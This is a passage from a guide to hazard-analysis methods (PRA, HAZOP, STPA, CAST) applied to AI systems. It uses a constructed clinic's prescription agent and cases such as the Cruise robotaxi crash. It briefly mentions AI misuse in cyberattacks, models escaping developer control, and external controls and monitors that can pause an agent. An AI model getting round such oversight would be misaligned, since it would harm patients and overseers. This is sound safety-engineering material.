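Gutfraind and Bier have a related objection to probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods for estimating the risk of a whole system. In its basic form, the analyst lists every adverse event, multiplies each one's yearly frequency by its consequences, and adds up the results. They consider this useful when the possible outcomes are clear and the main difficulty is estimating their probabilities. With language models, nobody can list all the outcomes, and attackers adapt to the defences. Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate, so their objection is partly that it is too early to use the method.

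*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) accepts part of this criticism, agreeing that analysts can't calculate an AI system's risk from the failure rates of its components. In its method, assessors instead describe a path from a feature of the AI to a harm in society and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. They then place the outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which range from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

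The bands avoid false precision, and assessors must record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them. If team members still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against complacency but may push many risks towards the top of the list. Broad bands also don't protect against a mistake about independence, since the clinic's two estimates, 7 and 369 a year, differ by more than a factor of ten. The framework's software was still in early user testing when the paper came out, and the paper doesn't test whether the estimates are accurate.

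The research organisation SaferAI has estimated the expected damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage from each success. To estimate how AI changes these numbers, the researchers asked experts what attackers could do with an AI that solves particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. As in the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, the chance of completing each step of an attack depends on having completed the previous one, which avoids LOPA's assumption of independence.

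In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and only nine of the 43 people invited took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and one expert's figure was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts. In the ransomware case, its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

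Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is harder when one says "likely" and another says "fairly likely". The benchmarks are also limited because they can't measure further improvement once an AI can solve every task.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable with probabilities for the rest. They argue that AI needs both, but that firm guarantees are hard to give for a model whose internal workings nobody fully understands. A deployer can still enforce some fixed requirements outside the model. For example, the clinic can make it impossible for the agent to approve a prescription, however likely it is to try.

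The two sides therefore disagree less about the clinic than about a new model that might help criminals or escape its developer's control. The clinic should measure its frequent errors, because without numbers it couldn't have known that asking patients was far more useful than a second automatic check. For rare or unprecedented harms, estimates can show which assumptions matter most, but they are a poor reason to leave out a safeguard.

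### Setting priorities without probabilities

If a team has no credible figures, it can still rank hazards by their worst loss and by the strength of the available controls. Leveson suggests four levels of control, from strongest to weakest. Designers may be able to eliminate the cause, reduce it through design, or detect it and limit the damage. At the weakest level, the only options are training and procedures. Four problems from the constructed clinic, all of which could kill a patient, might rank as follows:

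| Problem | Strongest practical control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The dispensing system automatically sends out any draft that has waited 48 hours | Remove this function | 1: eliminate |
| A hospital letter arrives late | Ask the patient, and have software hold the draft if anything has changed | 2: reduce |
| A new version of the model drafts wrong doses | Monitor the drafts, then pause the agent and hold its queue | 3: detect and limit |
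| A pharmacist opens a letter without reading it | Training and a staffing rule | 4: training and procedures |

The clinic should remove the automatic release at once, because doing so is simple and solves the problem completely. Most of its remaining effort should go to the last two rows, where the controls are weakest. The team should also rank a hazard higher if its main safeguard protects against several others, because a failure of that safeguard would expose patients to all of them.

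This ranking is rough, and Leveson acknowledges that four levels may be too simple. A well-run procedure can work better than badly designed software. She also assumes that stronger controls make accidents less likely, which she considers safer than relying on an invented probability. She doesn't test whether the ranking predicts accidents better than an ordinary risk matrix.

When AI replaces a process that already works safely, the team can instead ask what the change might make worse. Leveson describes a NASA project on new tools for air traffic controllers that aimed to preserve an already high level of safety. The analysts rated each tool on questions such as whether it would reduce safety margins, make controllers less aware of the situation, or change the skills they needed to take over. The clinic could ask whether its pharmacists could still process renewals by hand after a year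 of approving the agent's drafts.

If a severe hazard has only weak controls, the clinic can also limit the harm an error could cause. For example, it could have doctors, rather than the agent, continue to renew medicines for which a small dosing error can be fatal.

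## How well the methods find hazards, and how to check an analysis

The clinic in the constructed example can rank and control only the hazards its team has found, so before relying on the list, its managers would want to know how many hazards a HAZOP or an STPA usually misses. Nobody can estimate this with much confidence. Much of the published evidence comes from people who developed or promote one of the methods, and it usually includes a count of the hazards found but no measure of those missed.

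### Head-to-head comparisons

STPA's developers argue in several texts that it finds more than other techniques do. One of these texts, the introductory *STPA Primer*, calls the causes that STPA identifies a "superset" of those identified by other techniques. If this were always true, a team that had finished an STPA would learn nothing new from an FMEA or a fault tree.

The developers have some evidence for the claim. They analysed an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which another organisation had already drawn a high-quality fault tree, and judged the STPA more complete. But they were assessing their own analysis. Thomas (2020) compared STPA, HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA on a cooling system, but warned the audience that he had selected the STPA results to show how the methods differ, so the comparison can't show how often one method outperforms another.

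A more independent test comes from the University of Queensland. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods on driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal mine and a coal plant run by remote control. The two traditional methods were FMECA and preliminary hazard analysis, in which a team discusses what could go wrong, drawing mainly on experience. The others were STPA and SAfER (strategies analysis for enhancing resilience), in which the team asks which signs operators need to watch and how they might respond, for example by following the procedure, copying a colleague or guessing. Hassall had helped to develop SAfER, so the researchers weren't neutral about all four methods.

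They held a one-day workshop on each system in 2021, with eight or nine people from the industry, and gave each method 75 minutes. Participants then rated the methods out of five:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |

These ratings are too close to show which method is best. The highest and lowest effectiveness ratings differ by only 0.26 points, and they come from at most 17 people because the researchers had no follow-up survey from the first workshop. The workshops also covered the methods in the same order each time, with STPA last, when participants were most tired but also knew the system best. Most importantly, the ratings record only what participants thought of the methods, and nobody counted how many real hazards each method found or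 missed.

Hassall and colleagues observed that the four methods identified similar information. This counts against the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find and more, although 75 minutes is too short for a proper STPA. The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. They liked drawing the control structure because it helped them agree on how the system worked. They found FMECA hard to apply to people, and pointed out that preliminary hazard analysis depends on knowing what has gone wrong before, which is a problem with new technology.

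The researchers concluded that no single method was enough, and suggested combining parts of several. They had also screened over 600 papers for earlier comparisons and kept 20. They called the results of comparing traditional and modern methods "quite equivocal".

### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on its software since 2020. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes in detail the 26-hour analysis mentioned earlier, of a not-yet-launched system for showing road closures on Google Maps.

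The system received a full list of closures from an outside supplier. It compared each list with the previous one and sent only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the update to the map fails. When the third list arrives, 25th Street is on the second and third lists, so the system finds no change and never resends the closure. Drivers keep getting directions down a closed street. In STPA terms, the software's process model was wrong because it treated the previous list as always matching the map.

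The design had looked simple, and reviewers had approved it. In the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that he asked the developers for an hour and a half, and that they found about three gaps of this kind in that time.

Google has also reported results on a larger scale. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that STPA found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Their main example is an outage in 2021. A program that reclaims unused computing capacity received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut to that service's capacity. The cut was set to take effect several weeks later so that someone could object, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused the outage.

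An analyst using STPA would ask what information the program relied on and what information its human supervisors received, so the method could reveal the two problems. But a scenario is easier to find after it has happened, so a better test would give the design to analysts who had never heard of the outage.

The road closure case is stronger evidence, because the flaw was still in the design when the team found it. It shows that STPA can find serious problems that an ordinary design review has missed, and with little effort, but not that only STPA could have found them. A HAZOP team that applied "no" to the update step might well have asked what would happen when the next list arrived. The same developers might well have asked this too if someone had simply given them 26 hours to look for flaws. No one knows how many flaws the analysis missed.

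A small analysis can take little time if the team accepts an incomplete result. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes one for a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and estimated the total effort at about 50 hours. They considered the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

These successes also depended on skilled people. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days weren't enough to teach engineers to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. Google's three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. The constructed clinic has no in-house experts, so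 it shouldn't expect results like Google's from its first attempt.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give several teams the same system, documents and number of hours, and assign each team a method at random. Each method would need more than one team, because a single strong team could make a weak method look good. Some teams should use no formal method, to show how much of the result comes from the method and how much from giving careful people time to think.

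The organisers would also need known hazards to score the teams against. They could plant flaws in a design, or use an old design that later had accidents the teams don't know about. The judges shouldn't know which method produced which finding, and they should count false alarms as well as discoveries, because a team could otherwise raise its score by listing everything it can imagine.

Even deciding whether two teams have found the same hazard is difficult. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which describes an STPA tool built around a language model, compares analyses by different models. The tool's first version matched items by their labels, and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Later versions matched items by shared words, and then by meaning. Matching by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by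 words. A study of reliability could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same analyses, depending on how the researchers match items.

The clinic can't run an experiment like this, but it can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed. Suppose two small groups separately analyse the same part of the system. The first finds 20 scenarios, the second finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's scenarios. If its 25 scenarios are also about half of all the scenarios, the total is about 50. Together the groups have found 35, so about 15 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the obvious scenarios, which inflates the overlap. Even so, if the two lists differ a lot, the groups have a clear reason to keep looking.

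### Analyses written by language models

A language model can produce a professional-looking HAZOP worksheet in minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such worksheets are correct. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same engineering drawing of a process and the same prompt, then compared the models' worksheets with one written by experts.

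All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that they made sense as accounts of what could happen. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the 37% rate, only about 13 of those would be usable. The models also proposed procedures as safeguards too often, and procedures are usually weaker than design changes.

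The two scores can differ so much because HAZOP worksheets resemble one another. The entry "Valve fails closed, causing loss of flow and high temperature" makes sense for many pipes but not for others. A program that compares wording may give it a nearly perfect score even where it doesn't apply, while an engineer who knows the plant would reject it there.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable, so the rate of valid scenarios is probably higher now. A clinic that tries a newer model should still have a pharmacist judge whether each scenario could happen, instead of checking how closely the worksheet resembles a good one.

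Results for other methods were also mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of a model's responses about hazards contained something useful, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA.

One way to improve on this is to have ordinary code control the steps it can do reliably. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), the language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. A program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must either fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For each slot the model fills, the program creates another for a safety constraint. In the constructed clinic's table, the model couldn't skip any of the 24 slots.

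This prevents one kind of omission, but the answers in the slots can still be poor, and the program can't correct a bad diagram. If the model left the managers out of the control structure, the program wouldn't create any slots for pausing the agent, and the finished table would look just as complete.

The developers tested the tool partly by asking it to analyse itself. They had written 29 principles for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every call to a model, and checked how many reappeared in the analysis. The tool recovered 26 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 with a weaker pair of models, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. But the check only looked for certain wording, and the developers didn't test whether the tool finds more real hazards than a human team.

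They also reported an early experiment in which giving the tool stronger written principles seemed to make it cover all of the hazards specific to AI tools. When they repeated the experiment with the randomness in the model's output removed, the effect disappeared, and the tool covered the most of these hazards with no principles. Anyone testing a model as an analyst should run it several times before believing an impressive result.

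### What an AI draft does to the people reviewing it

The usual answer to these weaknesses is to have an expert review the model's draft. Siddique argues that this can make the expert worse at finding hazards, in four ways:

- The draft sets the terms. People think of more hazards like those already listed and fewer of any other kind.
- Checking what is on the page takes up time that people could spend looking for what isn't. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.
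- Someone who thinks of a hazard that the model didn't list may doubt their own judgement and drop it.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

In the constructed clinic, a model's draft might list wrong doses, misfiled letters and delays. The doctor would check those entries and correct a few, but she might never consider the patient who keeps asking for inhalers, which was one of the most valuable findings in the clinic's HAZOP.

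Siddique multiplies the four effects together. Suppose an analyst working alone would find 70% of the hazards, and each effect reduces the share she finds to 80% of what it was. She would then find 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 29%. The table shows how this affects the final list, assuming that the analyst and the model miss hazards independently of each other. All the figures are invented.

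| | Model finds 50% of hazards | Model finds 90% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 70% | 70% |
| Analyst reviews the model's draft | 64% | 93% |
| Analyst and model work separately, then combine their lists | 85% | 97% |

A team that reviews the weaker model's draft finds fewer hazards than a team that doesn't use AI, while a team that reviews the stronger model's draft finds many more. The case against reviewing drafts therefore gets weaker as models improve, but with either model the team finds more if people do their own analysis before they see the model's.

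The theory is plausible, but Siddique hasn't tested it on safety engineers. The 60% to 70% figure is an estimate, and nobody has measured the size of the other effects in hazard analysis. The best related evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Hazard analysis may or may not be beyond a current model's abilities.

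Siddique describes two other arrangements. In the first, a team does all of the analysis and uses the model only for formatting and for checking against standards, which avoids the four effects but gives up the model's ideas. In the second, people write a first analysis and then ask the model what they have missed. The second seems best for the clinic because it needs only one team and the doctor thinks about her own patients before she sees the model's suggestions. She may still doubt herself when the model's suggestions conflict with her views, so the team should keep her original list and record why it dropped any item.

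### Mistaking a detailed analysis for a safe system

The most serious criticism of these methods comes from Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who largely support them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they want AI developers to learn from safety engineering and consider STAMP a promising way to do so. But they warn that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts have drawn, and that it replaces the things people care about with simpler stand-ins. The more detailed the analysis is within that boundary, the more likely people are to conclude that the system is safe.

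They give a healthcare example of a careful team misled by the proxy it chose. Developers built a model to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been worried about bias. A careful analysis of how accurately the model predicted spending would only have made them more confident in it.

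Kroll and colleagues add that experience corrects this kind of mistake only slowly. Although an accident proves that something was wrong with a system, an unsafe system can run for a year without one. They also warn that safety paperwork can become a ritual that people complete because it is required, without it affecting any decision.

Practitioners reasonably reply that the methods were never meant to certify anything. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the aim at Google as managing known and potential hazards rather than proving that there are no problems. An STPA produces a list of requirements, not a pass or fail result, and the system's safety depends on how well people meet those requirements.

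But practitioners don't always talk this way. Klein and colleagues tell their audience that STPA produces a comprehensive list of "all the ways" a system can have a loss. A manager who hears that could easily assume that anything not on the list can't happen. The reply to Kroll and colleagues is convincing only if analysts state the limits of their work in the documents that managers read.

A second objection is that the analysis can add to the danger. Each new safeguard makes a system more complicated, and some accident researchers think complexity causes accidents. The clinic's STPA recommended that software stop a pharmacist from approving a draft until they have opened any new letters. If the letter system goes down, this lock could block every renewal, and patients would run out of medicine (H-2).

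Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues accept, that extra controls help if the team derives them from an explicit model of the system and checks them against it. Safeguards cause trouble when people add them separately and then forget them. Removing the hazard is better still, since it makes the system both safer and simpler. For the clinic, this means taking each new safeguard back through step three of the STPA and asking when it would be dangerous for the safeguard to act or fail to act.

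### Testing the people who rely on the analysis

When a manager approves a system based on a hazard analysis, it matters whether they understand the analysis. Their understanding has become harder to judge from the document, because a language model can now write a polished analysis that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the decision-maker's understanding directly.

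In one test, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis, without telling the decision-maker how many there are. To pass, the decision-maker must find and explain all of them, but well-argued false alarms don't count against anyone.

Another test borrows from HAZOP. The decision-maker has 90 minutes, without AI assistance, to look for unrecorded reasons to doubt the safety argument by going through the system description with six guidewords: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". An expert must judge at least two of these reasons new and credible. At the clinic, "assumed" might lead a manager to notice that the staffing rule assumes each check takes 90 seconds, although nobody has timed one.

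In a third test, an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them secret until the day of the test. The decision-maker has to predict how each change would affect the hazards, and needs at least five answers that are correct or well reasoned. For example, the expert might ask the clinic's manager what would happen if one of the two pharmacists left.

Decision-makers also keep a list of what they don't understand, and note whether the decision depends on each item. A manager doesn't need to know how a language model works internally to approve the agent, but she does need to be able to say why the team believes that pharmacists will notice a wrong dose.

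Barrett and colleagues haven't tried these tests on real decision-makers, so the pass marks are guesses. Someone could also do well on the tests and still approve an unsafe system under pressure from superiors. But the tests take few resources, and if a manager can't find any of the planted errors, it's important to learn that before the launch.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Someone who didn't take part in the analysis should review it. Kroll and colleagues point out that appointing an official critic has little effect if everyone treats the criticism as a formality. The reviewer therefore needs access to the system and its records, protection from retaliation, and a way to raise concerns directly with whoever decides on the launch.

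The earlier sections describe faults specific to HAZOP worksheets or to STPA. The checks below apply to both methods, with examples from the constructed clinic.

1. Ask who took part and what they knew. If no pharmacist or patient was in the room, look first for hazards that only they would recognise.
2. Watch the work being done, and note every person, tool or queue that is missing from the diagram.
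3. Read the list of what the team left out. If there isn't one, the team probably hasn't thought about its boundary.
4. Find out whether a language model wrote any of the analysis, which model it was, and whether people had written their own list first. If they only reviewed its draft, have someone who hasn't seen the draft analyse one part again.
5. Pick ten entries at random and ask a person who does the job whether each could really happen. Do the same with ten that the team marked as not applicable.
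6. Take some complaints and near misses that the team hasn't seen, and count how many the analysis anticipated.
7. Ask a second group to analyse one part separately, and use the overlap to estimate how much both groups missed.
8. Spend 90 minutes on a guideword sweep of the team's assumptions. Two or more credible new problems mean that the team should go back to work.
9. Check that each requirement has an owner and some evidence that it works.
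10. Take each new safeguard and ask what harm it could do.
11. Give the manager who will approve the system a copy of the analysis with planted errors in it.
12. Ask the managers to write down, before they see the results, which findings would stop the launch. If they can't name any, the analysis isn't going to affect their decision.
13. Strike out any sentence saying that the system "passed" or "is safe". Replace it with what the team examined, what it assumed and which problems are still open.

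## Investigating an AI incident with CAST

An analysis can pass all twelve checks and still miss a scenario that later hurts someone. When that happens, the team can investigate with CAST, the counterpart of STPA for a loss that has already occurred.

### The five parts

Leveson set out the procedure in a handbook in 2019. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, an online summary of the handbook, divides it into five parts:

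1. **Assemble the basic information.** The investigators define the system and its boundary, describe the loss, and name the hazard and the safety constraint that should have prevented it. They list the events without drawing conclusions, examine what the equipment did, and write down questions to answer later.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the controls that existed for this type of hazard.
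3. **Analyse each controller's part.** For each controller, they record what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, what it believed, and what made its actions seem right at the time.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These are problems that affect several controllers at once, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture, financial pressure or gradual change.
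5. **Plan improvements.** Each recommendation needs an owner, a schedule, a budget and some way of finding out whether it worked.

Suppose the busy-queue scenario has happened in the constructed clinic. A patient is in hospital because a pharmacist approved an old dose while the letter with the new one sat unopened in the record. In part one, the investigators would write that the pharmacist approved the draft without opening the letter, but not that she did so carelessly, because they don't yet know why she did it.

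The handbook treats human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning, and warns that people hide information when they expect blame. It also suggests looking for the words "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight. Saying that the pharmacist "should have opened the letter" means judging her by something the investigators learned later. She had 36 seconds per draft and a summary that mentioned no recent changes, so it is more useful to ask why the clinic gave her so little time and information. An employer or a court can still decide separately whether anybody was negligent.

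Root cause analysis, the more common approach, traces events backwards to one or a few causes that the organisation can fix. At the clinic, it might stop at the unopened letter and recommend retraining. CAST investigators would also have to explain the managers' same-day target and the weekly totals that hid the problem. A good root cause analysis can reach the managers too, but CAST makes it harder to stop early because investigators must explain the behaviour of every controller in the diagram.

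If the team did an STPA before the accident, the investigators should check whether the loss scenarios it identified include the accident. The scenario may be missing, the team may have found it without adding an effective control, or the system may have changed since the analysis. The clinic's team had predicted this accident, so the investigators would start by asking what happened to the staffing rule and the software limit the team recommended.

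### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise commissioned two reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined who knew what and whom they told, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Safety engineering was outside the scope of both. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons from them.

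The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just pulled away from a green light when the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and then fled. The impact sent her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her underneath. The software never recognised that a person was under the car. It stopped the car after about 20 feet (six metres) because it had detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

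In CAST terms, the hazard was the car moving with a person underneath it. The constraint is that after a collision the car must not move until someone or something has established where everyone is. Koopman recommends much the same rule but didn't use CAST, so the division into four controllers below and the entries marked "inferred" come from applying CAST to the published facts.

| Controller | Responsible for | What it believed | Why its actions made sense | Missing feedback |
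|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle software | Avoiding people, and reaching a safe stop after a collision | The car had been in a side impact | Its design treated pulling over as the safer option | Reliable detection of a person beneath the car |
| Remote staff | Helping the car, and reporting what they saw | The car had hit a pedestrian and was already pulling over | They may have thought that others were handling the emergency (inferred) | Any request for help before the car moved |
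| Management | Responding to the crash, informing regulators, and deciding whether the fleet kept running | At first, that the collision was minor; later, that it was a freak event another driver had caused | They felt under siege and feared more bad press | A direct account from the remote staff that night |
| Regulators | Granting and suspending permits, and overseeing vehicle safety | The car had hit the woman and then stopped (inferred) | Cruise's first written reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging | A full account of what the car did after the impact |

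About five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. Exponent calculated that the car could still have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a sign that the design was inadequate.

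Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. A CAST analysis can extend this explanation by looking at the feedback Cruise received. The company heard complaints whenever its cars stayed put, but it probably had little experience of what could go wrong if a car moved after hitting somebody. Designers responding to this feedback would naturally have favoured moving the car.

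The remote staff were contractors in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds, after it had already set off, and could see and hear much of what was happening. There is no sign that they called the emergency services, but a bystander did. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team in San Francisco classed it as minor because the remote staff had described it that way. Koopman finds that description unexplained. A CAST investigator would ask what the remote staff understood by "minor", whether they had any way to stop the car, and whose job it was to call an ambulance. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that anyone from Cruise spoke to the contractors until weeks later.

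Cruise had a plan for responding to crashes, but its staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive" and concentrated on the press. The fire department had emphasised that a robotaxi had pinned a pedestrian, and Cruise's managers wanted people to know about the Nissan's role in the crash. This was understandable given what they apparently knew that evening (inferred). They learned of the dragging by 3:45 the next morning, after retrieving the data themselves.

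By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including the chief executive, so missing information can't explain why the company did not volunteer it. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. CAST can help explain such a decision without excusing it. Eleven employees involved in the briefings later left, including the chief executive, but their departure alone would not have created a procedure for passing information from Arizona to San Francisco.

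The regulators are the hardest to analyse because Quinn Emanuel's remit excluded interviews with staff at California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department says it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise says it tried to show the full video but had internet problems. City officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging. The department received the video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Cruise kept its cars running in the meantime.

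Applying CAST to the whole control structure shows the same failure at three levels. The software lost track of the pedestrian, the account that reached San Francisco omitted the dragging, and the company then left it out of its reports to the federal regulator. This pattern suggests that regulators need a source of information that doesn't depend on a company whose permit is at stake, such as direct access to the car's recordings.

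Most of the other recommendations are Koopman's. After a collision, the car should wait briefly for remote staff, who should call the emergency services at once. The company should script and log each hand-off and pause the fleet after a serious injury. Koopman reached these recommendations without CAST, so an expert doesn't always need the method. CAST would add a check on whether each recommendation works, for example by staging mock crashes and timing how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the fleet.

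### Mislabelled cities in Google Maps

Red Hat, a software company, notes that CAST as written assumes a physical system but can be adapted to software outages. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) reports that Google has used CAST on major incidents for three years. It describes an incident in which Google Maps displayed names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". "Balance" is the US Census Bureau's term for what remains of a merged city and county after the Bureau counts the smaller towns separately. No AI model misbehaved in this incident, but anyone who tests models on a sample of cases would recognize the mistake.

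Google's specialists had evaluated the new census data before publishing it. They found no problems in four states, but the wrong names were in six others. The original postmortem identified two root causes: the evaluation tool couldn't detect incorrect city names, and the import policy didn't specify how to choose a sample. The postmortem's recommendations included flagging brackets and other special characters, checking prominent cities, and having a team review datasets that could affect searches.

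These fixes were sensible, but a better sampling rule can still miss errors. If the specialists had picked four of the 50 states at random, they would have had a 59% chance of missing all six affected states. They would have needed to check 19 states for a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking prominent cities would have caught this error because Indianapolis is one of them, but the next error might affect only small towns.

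In the CAST analysis, Barroso asked why the import team had kept its policy. The team believed the policy would catch any problem because previous datasets had been uniform across the country. The team was also importing census data with city information for the first time. Checking a sample of states had worked well until the team used a dataset whose errors were concentrated in a few states.

The analysis also covered the response, which neither of the original root causes addressed. Engineers took a long time to restore the old data because they didn't think it was necessary. They didn't know how many cities were affected, and the division of responsibility between them and the import team was unclear. A better name checker would not have made the next rollback faster. Across the whole structure, evaluation, tools and incident response had not kept up with the growth of the datasets.

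Barroso also explains that investigators often stop too soon because they settle on a cause that is familiar, simple, fixable and politically acceptable, and because they find it hard to trace events back through a person's decision. But Barroso exaggerates the contrast with CAST by describing root cause analysis as purely technical, since the original postmortem had recommended a new review team. CAST did find more to fix, though the case doesn't show whether those fixes prevented more incidents.

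### The Software Engineering Institute's incident study

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) looked for patterns across 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They chose cases in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. Walsh and Schulker both work at SEI and took part in the drone wargame described earlier.

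The incidents in the database involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mostly from vehicles and other mobile systems that came too close to something. Others were loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits, mainly from systems that help people make decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, so a team can borrow from older hazard lists in the first step of an STPA. The counts don't measure how often AI causes each kind of harm, because the database contains only reported incidents.

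Walsh and Schulker then used CAST to analyze one incident, involving a care-management model that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Kroll and colleagues also discuss this model. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Administrators approved a model that they couldn't inspect. Its engineers knew little about the medical and social context and had no better measure of need. Doctors trusted the model and showed a bias similar to the model's when they assigned patients themselves. None of these people received feedback on how well the model worked in practice.

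One recommendation was to predict something closer to illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The others were to publish anonymised results, involve medical experts and a wider range of people in the design, and consider other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the model. Walsh and Schulker warn that giving doctors the final decision helps only if the doctors don't share the model's bias.

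Some of the explanations stop too early. "Trusted the model" doesn't explain why trusting it seemed reasonable to a doctor. The analysis lists the lack of a better measure as a reason for using spending, then recommends a better measure, so an investigator should ask whether the engineers had access to data on chronic conditions. Cost limited the number of places in the programme, but none of the recommendations concerns who set that limit. Investigators could have pursued all three points by interviewing people at the hospitals.

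### Whether the model is usually the cause

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that accidents come from the whole system. It reviews more than 700 incidents and keeps 68 conversations in which a chatbot or similar application harmed the organisation that deployed it, usually by damaging its reputation. It attributes 76% of the incidents to model flaws, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws, and concludes that the limitations of language models are the main risk for deployers.

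The 76% partly reflects the incidents themselves. More than a third involved misinformation or fabrication, a well-known weakness of language models, and many of those would not have happened if the model had never invented facts.

But it also reflects where the inquiry stopped. Le Jeune and colleagues included an incident only if all or much of the conversation was public. A transcript contains what the model wrote, but not how the company had tested it, who was monitoring it or why managers thought it was ready. None of the three categories covers a management decision either. An investigator who used these categories and had only the car's recordings would probably have attributed the Cruise crash to a model flaw.

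The study suggests that missing safeguards also mattered. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the 68 conversations through ten moderation systems, and commercial content filters caught only 10% to 50% of them. General-purpose language models given a list of hazards to look for did much better, catching 75% to 90% while wrongly flagging 4% to 8% of corrected conversations. An outside check might therefore have stopped many of the harmful answers without any change to the model. The test probably overstates how well the checkers work, because the list of hazards came from the same incidents. Some of the incidents, including the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, also happened before such checkers existed.

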